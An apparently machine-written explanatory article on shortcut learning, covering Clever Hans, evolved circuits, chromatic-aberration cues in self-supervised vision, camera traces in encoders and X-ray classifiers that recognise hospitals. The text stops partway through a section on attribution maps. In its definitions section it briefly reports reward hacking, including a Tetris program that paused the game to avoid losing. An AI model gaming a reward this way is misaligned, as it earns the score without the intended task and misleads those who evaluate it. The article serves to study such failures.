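# How learned models exploit unmonitored information in their training environments

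## What these shortcuts are and why training finds them

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model learns to score well in training without acquiring the ability its designers intended. An image classifier meant to recognise cows may detect grass instead, because most photographs of cows also show grass, and then fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such failures under one name and noted that animal psychologists had long known the same problem as unintended cue learning.

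The best-known animal case is Clever Hans, a horse that in the early 1900s appeared to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911), showed that the horse could do none of these things. After posing a problem, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners made these movements involuntarily, and neither they nor the spectators had noticed them.

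*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an electronic case. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, that ran at 25 kilohertz and used ten transistors and no capacitors. An evolutionary algorithm, a search method that keeps and recombines the best-scoring candidates, configured real circuits on a board and scored each one by its measured output. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell got the search started by giving credit for a strong output signal even if it was noise. Ten of twenty runs produced working oscillators, but some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits had amplified radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, which were steady enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score. Tracks on the printed circuit board served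 as the aerial.

### Definitions

A shortcut is a way of scoring well in training without using the ability or representation the designers wanted. It depends on an information route, which is any path by which facts about the right answer reach the model, such as an input feature, a file, timing or a physical signal. Hans used the sight of the questioner's head. Later cases involve a hospital's marker on an X-ray, or a published fix that a coding agent can look up. The intended representation is the internal description of the world that the designers expected the task to produce, such as the shape of an animal or the logic of a program.

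A route is unmonitored if the designers neither measured nor blocked it, usually because they did not know it existed. For example, Layzell's scoring formula gave no credit for frequencies at or below 60 hertz, so that the 50-hertz hum of the British mains would not be counted as oscillation. But he had not foreseen the radio signals from the PCs.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and one on location. The network learned location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed. People expect shape to be the right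 rule, but nothing in the training data marks it as such.

A shortcut differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples and fails on fresh examples from the same source. A model that has learned a shortcut succeeds on those fresh examples because they contain the same cue, and it fails only when the cue no longer matches the answer. Train-test leakage occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into the training set, so a model can score well by memorizing them. A leak in the broader sense is information about the answer that is present in the environment by mistake, and it can make a shortcut possible even when the training and test sets share no items. Tampering with the score means altering the measurement, for instance by editing the program that grades the work. A model that uses a leaked answer does not alter the grader, and the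 answer it submits may be correct.

Tampering mostly concerns agents, which learn from reward rather than from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, chooses an action using its policy (the learned rule that maps observations to actions), and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. Because the reward measures only results, two policies that earn the same reward get the same reinforcement, even if they used different methods. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program for the game Tetris that learned to pause the game to avoid losing. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward or test score without doing the intended task. Exploiting leaked information and tampering are both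 kinds of reward hacking.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature to explain why a model would settle on a shortcut when the intended cue is also present and more reliable. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the correct label. Availability is how easily the model can extract the feature from its input. A large, bright or frequently repeated feature is highly available, while one that the model can recover only through a chain of nonlinear operations is less available.

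At each training step, gradient descent calculates how the loss, a number that grows with the model's errors, would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A small change to a weight attached to a strong signal changes the output a lot, so that weight receives a large adjustment early in training.

A model with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The intended cue equals y on every example. The shortcut cue is 5s, where s is also +1 or −1 and agrees with y on 90% of examples, so that the average of s times y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The model's output is

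f = w₁·y + w₂·5s,

and the loss on each example is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f)). With both weights at zero, every example has the same influence on the gradient. The first step therefore moves each weight in proportion to the average of its cue times y. That average is 1 for the intended cue and 5 × 0.8 = 4 for the shortcut, so the weights stand in the ratio 1 to 4.

The shortcut's weight is four times the intended cue's, but the shortcut moves the output 20 times as much (4 × 5 against 1 × 1), although it is less reliable. The factor of five enters twice, once in the size of the step and once in the size of the input. On the tenth of the examples where the cues disagree, the output has the wrong sign. After one step the model is in effect a pure shortcut classifier with 90% training accuracy, and it would score 10% on data where s agreed with y only 10% of the time.

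### What longer training changes

In this example, more training corrects the errors the shortcut causes. The logistic loss gives the most influence to examples that the model still gets wrong. Once the model classifies the agreeing 90% correctly by a wide margin, they contribute little to the gradient, and the other 10% dominate it. Training on those examples raises w₁ and lowers w₂. With small steps, the shortcut's contribution to the output climbs quickly to about 2 and then declines, while the intended cue's contribution keeps rising. They cross at about 1.4, and from then on the model classifies every example correctly, whatever the value of s. The shortcut's contribution eventually settles near 1.1 (half the natural logarithm of 9), while the intended cue's grows without limit.

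Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the general result behind this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If a linear rule can classify all the training data correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the greatest distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. The smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side point in this direction. Agreeing examples require w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1 and disagreeing ones require w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, and the limiting direction puts no weight on the shortcut.

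Training approaches that limit slowly, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a phase in which the weights grow while their direction slowly rotates. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) puts the best convergence rate for a fixed step size at 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps. If training stops early, the shortcut may still determine much of the output.

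Now suppose that s agrees with y on every training example. The shortcut then never causes an error, so training never lowers its weight. Each step changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 5, which is also the maximum-margin direction, and the shortcut contributes 25 times as much as the intended cue however long training lasts. If s later reverses, the model gets every example wrong. Many cases in later sections resemble this one more than the first, because a leak is often perfectly reliable for as long as it lasts.

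Even an imperfect shortcut can survive long training if the model has another way to fit the exceptions. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same set-up, with a perfect cue and a shortcut that is ten times as large and right 90% of the time. They added 298 noise inputs and trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. It reached 100% accuracy in training. On test data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, it scored under 40%, and it was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model used the shortcut for the majority of examples and memorised the noise that accompanied each exception. Puli and colleagues proved that under such conditions the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue, so the theorem under which the two-input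 model overcomes its shortcut implies that this model keeps relying on its own. The model had fewer weights than training examples, which rules out the usual explanation that it had too much capacity.

As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that push all examples towards the same margin. In the two-input example, an equal margin on agreeing and disagreeing examples forces w₂ to zero. This works only if the training data include some disagreeing examples. When both cues are perfect in training, many mixtures of the two give equal margins, and the data give no basis for choosing between them.

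### Deeper networks and simple functions

Hermann and colleagues tested whether networks with hidden layers behave like the linear model. They generated data from two features, scaled one up to make it more available, and measured how much more each trained network relied on it than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models were close to the optimum. Adding a single nonlinear hidden layer produced a bias towards the more available feature, and greater depth increased that bias. With a large enough difference in scale, networks relied mainly on the less predictive feature.

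They also derived the trade-off for a very wide two-layer network, under simplifying assumptions that include a polynomial approximation. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is how far apart it places the two classes on average, which rises with predictivity. When two features are equally predictive, the more available one always dominates. A linear network doesn't have this bias toward the more available feature.

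A standard image network showed the same pattern. When it classified scenes containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, it relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably. On photographs of birds against land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in unusual surroundings. This is some evidence that backgrounds act as shortcuts partly because they fill so much of the frame.

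Researchers often describe this as a simplicity bias: among the many functions that fit the training data, gradient descent tends to reach simple ones first. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual classification loss does little to drive further learning once a simple predictor works. What counts as simple depends on the model. Their star-and-moon network had an input for every pixel position, which made location easy to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have used location this way. A cue that is simple for a network may also not be obvious to a person, since image classifiers use fine patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye. Designers who look only for cues they would find easy themselves can therefore miss the ones the model uses.

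### Shortcut and core features as competitors

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tried to explain why the shortcut sometimes fades during training and sometimes stays. They used Colored-MNIST, in which a network must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Nine tenths of the low digits are red and nine tenths of the high ones are green. Colour accounts for 25.43% of the variation in the raw pixel data and digit class for 16.61%, so colour is the more available cue. The network learned colour first, and digit class became dominant only later. When the researchers added random noise to the images, colour stayed dominant.

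The paper's theory treats each training example as a player in a repeated game. Each player chooses between two strategies, pushing the network's weights towards the part that detects the core feature (the digit) or the part that detects the shortcut (the colour). The payoff is the drop in that example's own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. The game has two equilibria, one in which every example follows the core strategy and one in which every example follows the shortcut strategy. Under the paper's assumptions, training reaches the shortcut equilibrium when each step is computed from the whole dataset, but reaches the core equilibrium when each step is computed from a small random batch, because some batches happen to contain enough core-strategy players for that strategy to have the higher payoff. The model also allows for a starting point that favours the shortcut so heavily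 that training can hardly reverse the bias.

The experimental results went in the direction the theory predicts, though the effect on accuracy was modest. After training with the whole dataset in each batch, the network's gradients still sorted the examples by colour, and accuracy on ordinary test images was 97.10%. After training in batches of 128, the gradients sorted the examples by digit, and accuracy was 98.06%. A rule based on colour alone would score about 90%, so both networks had learned a good deal about digits. The theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features, and it covers only learning from labelled examples, so how far it applies to agents is an open question.

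### Three tests

Pfungst's work with Hans contains early forms of the three tests that researchers still use to find shortcuts.

A shifted test puts the model in conditions where the shortcut no longer agrees with the right answer. Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them. When the questioner knew the number, 98% of 42 answers were right; when nobody present could see the card, 8% of 49 were. A fall like that shows that the earlier score depended on something the shift removed, but it doesn't identify what that was. Von Osten, the horse's owner, believed that Hans could hear questions spoken inwardly, which would also explain the fall. A model may also fail because the new conditions are unfamiliar, which is why Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial. If the score holds up, the test has ruled out only the shortcuts that the shift would have broken. Changing the sizes of the stars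 and moons would expose a network that counts white pixels but not one that uses location.

An ablation test removes an input and checks whether performance changes. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could still see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. Because he wore the blinders in both conditions, discomfort could not explain the difference. An incomplete ablation can hide this dependence on the input. In 39 of the 108 trials in an earlier series with smaller blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Counting them as "not seen", as von Osten did, gives a success rate of about 53% for that condition, which makes it seem that the horse did not need to see the questioner.

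A drop in performance after an ablation can also mislead. Some of the circuits that Bird and Layzell describe stopped oscillating when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. But they worked with the iron on or off if the computer had set them up again first. They apparently depended on an electrical state left over from set-up, which disconnecting the iron had disturbed.

Researchers can also remove the intended input and keep everything else, for instance by asking a system questions about a film without giving it the film. A good score shows that the system can do well using other information, but not whether it relies on that information when it has the film.

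An intervention test changes the suspected cue while keeping the true answer fixed. Pfungst asked Hans to tap 13 but deliberately stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When Pfungst asked him to add 3 and 4 and waited until 14 to move, Hans tapped 14. A similar test for image networks uses a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label an elephant. When the output follows the cue, the cue is a cause of the output, which neither of the other tests establishes so directly. It need not be the only cause, and the model may still have some of the intended ability.

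A negative result rules out only the cue that the experimenter tested. A Mr Schillings, one of Hans's regular questioners, tried to disturb the horse with movements. Hans did not respond to the particular movements he chose, and Schillings concluded that visual signs of any kind played no part.

### Four senses of realism

Designers who discover a shortcut often try to make the training environment more realistic, meaning closer to the conditions in which the model will be used. But an environment can be realistic in at least four senses, and making it more realistic in one can leave a shortcut intact or even create a new one.

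Using natural data, such as photographs instead of drawings or real documents instead of generated ones, offers little protection against shortcuts. Natural data contains correlations from the world, and the camera and the people who collect the data add others. Cows often stand on grass, for example, so a model can use the grass in a photograph to identify the cow. Geirhos and colleagues observe that very large natural datasets still contain many shortcuts.

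A robot trained in simulation may depend on details of the simulated scene and then fail in a real room. Varying colours, textures, sizes and lighting during training helps a good deal, because a cue that changes at random stops predicting anything. But someone has to choose what to vary, and they will leave out any shortcut they don't know to look for.

More accurate physics can also add shortcuts. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation contains only the interactions its programmers put into it, so a simulated circuit could never have come to use radio waves. A real circuit board is as physically accurate as an environment can be, so it offered routes that nobody had thought of. When Layzell simulated one of the evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected it to have, the simulated circuit did not oscillate.

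The last sense is the absence of the answer. In real use nobody knows the answer in advance, or at least the model can't reach it, whereas a training environment has to contain it somewhere to compute a score. An environment is sealed once its designers have removed the known leaks. Pfungst's unseen cards are an example, and so are his calendar questions, which show how a seal can fail. Hans got 4 of 14 dates right although the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper, who did know them, was standing nearby. When Pfungst moved on to more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out, Hans stopped answering correctly.

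## Image networks that located patches by lens colour errors

Training an image classifier usually requires people to label the pictures, which is slow and expensive when there are millions. Self-supervised learning gets its labels from the data instead. Designers hide or scramble something about each picture and train a network to recover it, an exercise called a pretext task. Researchers want the representation the network forms while learning to do this, which they reuse for tasks such as recognising objects. A high score on the pretext task is therefore little evidence of a useful representation if the network reached it by a shortcut.

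### The patch-position task

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, took their idea from language processing, where models learn useful representations of words by predicting the words around them. They cut a 96-by-96-pixel patch from a photograph and a second patch from one of the eight positions around it (above, upper right and so on). A network received only the two patches and had to identify which position the second came from.

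The parts of an object have a characteristic arrangement, so anyone who recognises one patch as a cat's ear and the other as its nose can work out roughly how they were placed. Someone who sees only fur and edges has to guess. Doersch and colleagues argued that a network would have to recognise objects and their parts to do well. To encourage this, they had two identical stacks of layers process the patches separately and merge only near the end, so that most of the interpretation had to happen one patch at a time. They trained the network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, without using the labels.

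The researchers anticipated some shortcuts. A line or texture that continues from one patch into the next reveals their positions, so they left a 48-pixel gap between patches and randomly shifted each patch by up to 7 pixels in each direction.

### How a lens gives away position

To check what the network had learned, Doersch and colleagues took random patches and looked up the patches it represented most similarly. Many of the matches made sense, but some came from the same position in their photographs, regardless of what the patches showed. The researchers traced these matches to chromatic aberration, a colour error in camera lenses.

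A lens bends light of different wavelengths by slightly different amounts, so the red, green and blue versions of an image can differ slightly in size. In some cameras the green version is a little smaller than the other two. All three line up at the centre of the picture, but elsewhere each green point falls slightly closer to the centre than the matching red and blue points. At a sharp edge this leaves a thin fringe of green on one side and magenta (red plus blue) on the other.

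Suppose the green image is smaller by a fraction e, and let p be a point's position measured from the centre. Its green copy lies at (1 − e)p, so the offset between the colours is

d = −e·p.

The offset points towards the centre and grows with distance from it, so a single patch with a clear edge can reveal where on the lens it came from. For two patches from one photograph,

d₂ − d₁ = −e·(p₂ − p₁).

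The difference between the offsets thus points in the opposite direction to the step from the first patch to the second. A network can pick the right answer without measuring the strength of the aberration, because the eight answers differ only in direction. If e were 0.2%, two horizontally neighbouring patches, whose centres are 144 pixels apart, would differ in offset by about 0.3 pixels, which a person looking at them would probably not notice.

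Merging the stacks late did not prevent the shortcut because, like the intended solution, it needs only information that each stack can extract from its own patch. The gap between patches did not prevent it either, because the cue doesn't depend on the patches touching. The problem came from using natural photographs, because a drawing has no lens error unless someone adds one.

Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict the absolute coordinates of single patches, to confirm that position was recoverable. Its overall accuracy was not very high, but on the 10% of images where it did best, its root-mean-square error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

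Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, later studied the cue deliberately, as a way of detecting cropped photographs. They divided each picture into 16 cells and trained a network to identify the cell a patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. It did best on detailed patches with many edges, often with visible colour fringes, and badly on smooth or blurred ones. In a form of intervention test, the researchers exaggerated the inward shift of green in the test photographs, and the network located patches considerably better. Strengthening vignetting, the darkening of a photograph towards its edges, also helped, so colour fringes were not the only trace of the lens.

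### What the colour fixes changed

Doersch and colleagues tried two ways of closing the route. The first, projection, removes the part of every pixel's colour that lies along the green–magenta axis. With a = [−1, 2, −1] for red, green and blue, they multiplied each pixel by

B = I − aᵀa/(aaᵀ).

Pure green (0, 1, 0) becomes the grey (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and magenta (1, 0, 1) becomes the lighter grey (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), while differences between red and blue remain. The second method, colour dropping, keeps one randomly chosen colour channel in each patch and replaces the other two with faint noise, which leaves no offset between channels to measure.

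After projection, the coordinate network's error on its best 10% of images rose from 0.255 to 0.321, which removed a little over half of its advantage over guessing the centre. The remaining advantage could have several sources, including the usual layout of scenes, with sky at the top, and the faint step in brightness that projection leaves where the coloured fringe used to be.

The representations learned with these fixes improved object detection on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test, when Doersch and colleagues used them as the starting point for a detector. Mean average precision, a detection score out of 100, was 39.8 for the same architecture trained from scratch, 45.7 after pre-training with projection and 46.3 with colour dropping. A network pre-trained on ImageNet's human labels reached 54.2. The paper reports no detection score for a network pre-trained without either fix, so these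 figures do not show how much the lens shortcut would have lowered the score.

There is also some doubt about the original reasoning that the task depends on recognising objects. With the colour fix in place, the network chose the right position 38.4% of the time, against 12.5% by chance, and people do about as well. If recognising objects were the key, the network should have done better on patches taken from inside objects, but its accuracy there was nearly the same, at 39.2%. It had learned something about objects, but apparently almost as much about the layout of everything else.

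### The same problem in later methods

The next pretext tasks needed similar precautions. Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut pictures into nine tiles, shuffled them and trained a network to identify the shuffle. They put random gaps between the tiles, shifted the colour channels at random and used greyscale images. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) used greyscale images 67% of the time. This improved the network's performance but did not completely solve the problem, and removing colour altogether made the representation less useful for other tasks. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) instead blurs only the colour information and leaves brightness sharp, which removes the colour fringes but preserves broad areas of colour, such as the green of grass.

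Contrastive learning replaced hand-made puzzles with a more general task. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, described a method called SimCLR that makes two altered copies, or views, of each photograph and trains a network to match them among thousands of views of other photographs. For views i and j of one photograph, with vectors zᵢ and zⱼ, the loss is

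−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over every other view in the batch. The loss falls whenever the two views of a photograph resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Any property that they share and other photographs lack will do.

When the views are just random crops, a network can match them by colour. Most crops of a photograph have a similar mix of colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell photographs apart. They conjectured that networks were using this cue, and their results fit that explanation. No single type of alteration produced good representations, even though the network could match the views almost perfectly. Combining crops with random colour distortion made matching harder and the representations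 much better. Raising the strength of the distortion from one eighth to full increased the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the representation from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur brought it to 64.5%. The accuracy of ordinary supervised training fell from 77.0% to 75.4% across the same settings. Training on human labels doesn't reward matching two crops by their colour mix, so there was less to gain from destroying that cue.

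SimCLR had another leak, which came from batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales a network's signals using averages over a group of examples. Training ran on many processors, and the averages were taken over the examples on one processor. Both views of a photograph were on the same processor, so these local averages carried information about which views belonged together. Chen and colleagues removed this leak by computing the averages over all processors.

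### Training a filter to remove shortcuts

All these fixes depended on a researcher noticing the cue. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, tried to automate the search. They assumed that the features a network exploits first are also the easiest for an opponent to spoil. Their method puts a small second network, which they call a lens (it has nothing to do with the camera's), in front of the one being trained. The filter receives a picture x and outputs an altered picture L(x). The main network learns the pretext task from the altered pictures, while the filter learns to minimise

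−(pretext loss) + λ·‖x − L(x)‖².

The first term rewards the filter for making the task harder. The second penalises it for changing the picture, and λ sets the balance between the two. The filter does best by erasing small details that reveal a lot about the answer, such as colour fringes or watermarks.

Minderer and colleagues tested the filter by planting a shortcut. The pretext task was to tell which way up a small picture was, and they shifted the colour channels so that the shift revealed the orientation. A classifier trained on the resulting representation recognised 19.3% of objects, compared with 81.8% without the cue. With the filter, accuracy recovered to 73.5%.

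On ImageNet the gains were smaller, partly because the baselines already included the hand-made precautions. Accuracy rose from 40.2% to 42.1% on the patch-position task and from 37.2% to 40.9% on jigsaw puzzles. On the patch-position task, the filter mostly altered colour fringes at high-contrast edges, which shows that it had found chromatic aberration without being programmed to look for it.

The filter does not distinguish shortcuts from useful features. On the orientation task it also painted over the eyes and noses of dogs, which easily reveal which way is up but also help identify a dog. Minderer and colleagues therefore combined the representations of the filtered and unfiltered pictures, so the shortcut information stays available to later tasks. The filter also missed broad colour shifts, because the squared penalty is high when every pixel changes a little, and the patch-position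 task still needed a separate step to standardise colour. When they applied the filter to SimCLR, ImageNet accuracy fell slightly at every setting, probably because the hand-made distortions already served the same purpose, although the average score on a set of 19 other tasks rose from 48.79 to 51.51. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) adds that the approach is restricted to self-supervised learning.

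### Camera traces in modern encoders

An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a vector for other programs to use. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether the vectors from 47 encoders contained information about the camera and later processing, such as JPEG compression. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier to predict these facts from its vectors. These traces were strongest in encoders trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP. With the best of these encoders, the classifier identified the level of compression, sharpening or resizing with over 80% accuracy (chance is 17% for compression and 33% for the other two).

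Camera identification is harder to test fairly because people photograph different things with different cameras, and a classifier could use the subject to guess the camera. Ramos and colleagues therefore blacked out the central 95% of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects. With every caption-trained encoder, the classifier still identified the correct manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and with some more than 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

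The researchers also ran interventions, because information can be present in a vector without affecting anything. They classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours in a reference set and changed only the compression of the reference pictures. Accuracy rose when pictures of the correct class shared the test picture's compression and all the others had a different one, and it fell when this arrangement was reversed. Accuracy barely changed when the whole reference set had one setting and the test picture had another. A standard robustness test uses this last arrangement, so it would have missed the problem.

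They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, with a smartphone and with an older digital camera, and used one photograph to search for the other. An encoder's accuracy could be nearly perfect when the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera, but fall below 85% when they came from the same type as the query photograph.

Self-supervised encoders were the least affected overall. Their training uses heavy colour distortion and blurring, similar to the precautions earlier researchers took against lens and colour shortcuts. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with such distortions and found much weaker processing traces, but a smaller, less consistent effect on camera traces. Distortion doesn't fully explain the difference, because SigLIP, another caption-trained family, carries less information about compression despite being trained without it.

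Most of the same researchers investigated the cause in a follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026). They found that subject and camera settings are correlated in web photographs. For instance, pictures captioned as football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then planted a correlation by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varying how many of its pictures used it. When the setting was unrelated to class, the trained network's vectors revealed almost nothing about it. As the correlation grew, they revealed more, and accuracy on the original test pictures eventually dropped, while accuracy on test pictures with the same planted correlation rose. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not tied to class. This suggests that a network learns to respond to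 fine pixel traces in general.

That generality helps in fixing the problem. Stojnić and colleagues tested colour distortion and blur during training, as well as an added linear layer trained to prevent a classifier from predicting the JPEG setting. The table gives their results for a standard network trained on ordinary ImageNet. The two middle columns show how much object recognition accuracy changes, in percentage points, when compression or resizing favours the right class instead of the wrong ones.

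| Fix | JPEG setting identified | Effect of compression | Effect of resizing | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 78.2% |
| Distortion and blur | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 76.5% |

The added layer was trained only on compression, but it also reduced the effect of resizing. Even with both fixes, the JPEG setting could still be identified more often than the 17% expected by chance, and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Accuracy improved on unfamiliar kinds of picture. With distortion and blur alone, it rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches.

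Stojnić and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce pictures of the ImageNet classes, and saved them all with the same high-quality JPEG settings. Networks trained on these pictures were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs, probably because the generator had learned from photographs and reproduced their traces along with their subjects.

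## X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Hospitals differ in their X-ray machines, image processing and labelling habits, and these differences leave traces in the images. Hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are. A network trained to find disease in X-rays from several hospitals can therefore raise its score by identifying which hospital each image came from.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

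Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling also contributed to the difference, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

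The researchers trained a standard image network on NIH data, Mount Sinai data or both, and tested it on new patients. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
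|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test. Within the two hospitals it scored only 0.733 and 0.805, so it was hardly better than the single-hospital networks at telling sick from healthy patients in the same hospital. Its high pooled score came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

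Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and gives every image from hospital A a higher score than every image from hospital B.

| Hospital | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| B | 30 | 2,970 | 1% |

In a random pair of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the first comes from hospital A with probability 300/330 = 0.909, and the second comes from hospital B with probability 2,970/3,670 = 0.809. Both are true of 73.6% of pairs, which the rule ranks correctly because it places patients from A above patients from B. In another 24.7% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The rule's AUC is therefore 0.736 + 0.247/2 ≈ 0.86, but within either hospital it is 0.5. On the real pooled data, Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate.

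This shortcut requires a network to recognise the hospital, which proved easy. A separate network trained to do so identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which looks different in different hospitals. The token wasn't necessary, though. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

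That experiment shows only that the information was available. To test whether pneumonia networks used it, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied each hospital's pneumonia rate while keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. When NIH had the higher rate instead, the AUCs were 0.849 and 0.683. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap between the pooled and Indiana results was statistically significant for every unbalanced training set but not the balanced one.

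Training and using a network in a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency-department images without error in 6,254 test cases, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

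### COVID-19 and the perfect shortcut

In 2020 many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. A network that relied on such a difference would make no training errors, so training would not correct it, as in the two-input model with a perfectly reliable shortcut.

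In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images in scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They assembled a second dataset that seemed safer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain. But the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups of images covered different periods.

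DeGrave (2024) reports in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that a network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the second dataset. A network trained on the second dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from its own sources and 0.70 on the first dataset. The first network therefore lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost more than half. Nine other network designs, including three built specifically for COVID-19, showed similar drops.

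The gap persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image, so unusually severe disease in the published images, which would make the two datasets different tasks, did not explain it. Simpler networks generalised no better, so excess capacity was not the cause either.

### What attribution maps can show

To find out which cues the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues made attribution maps, also called saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the output. Their method, Expected Gradients, gives pixel i the value

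φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

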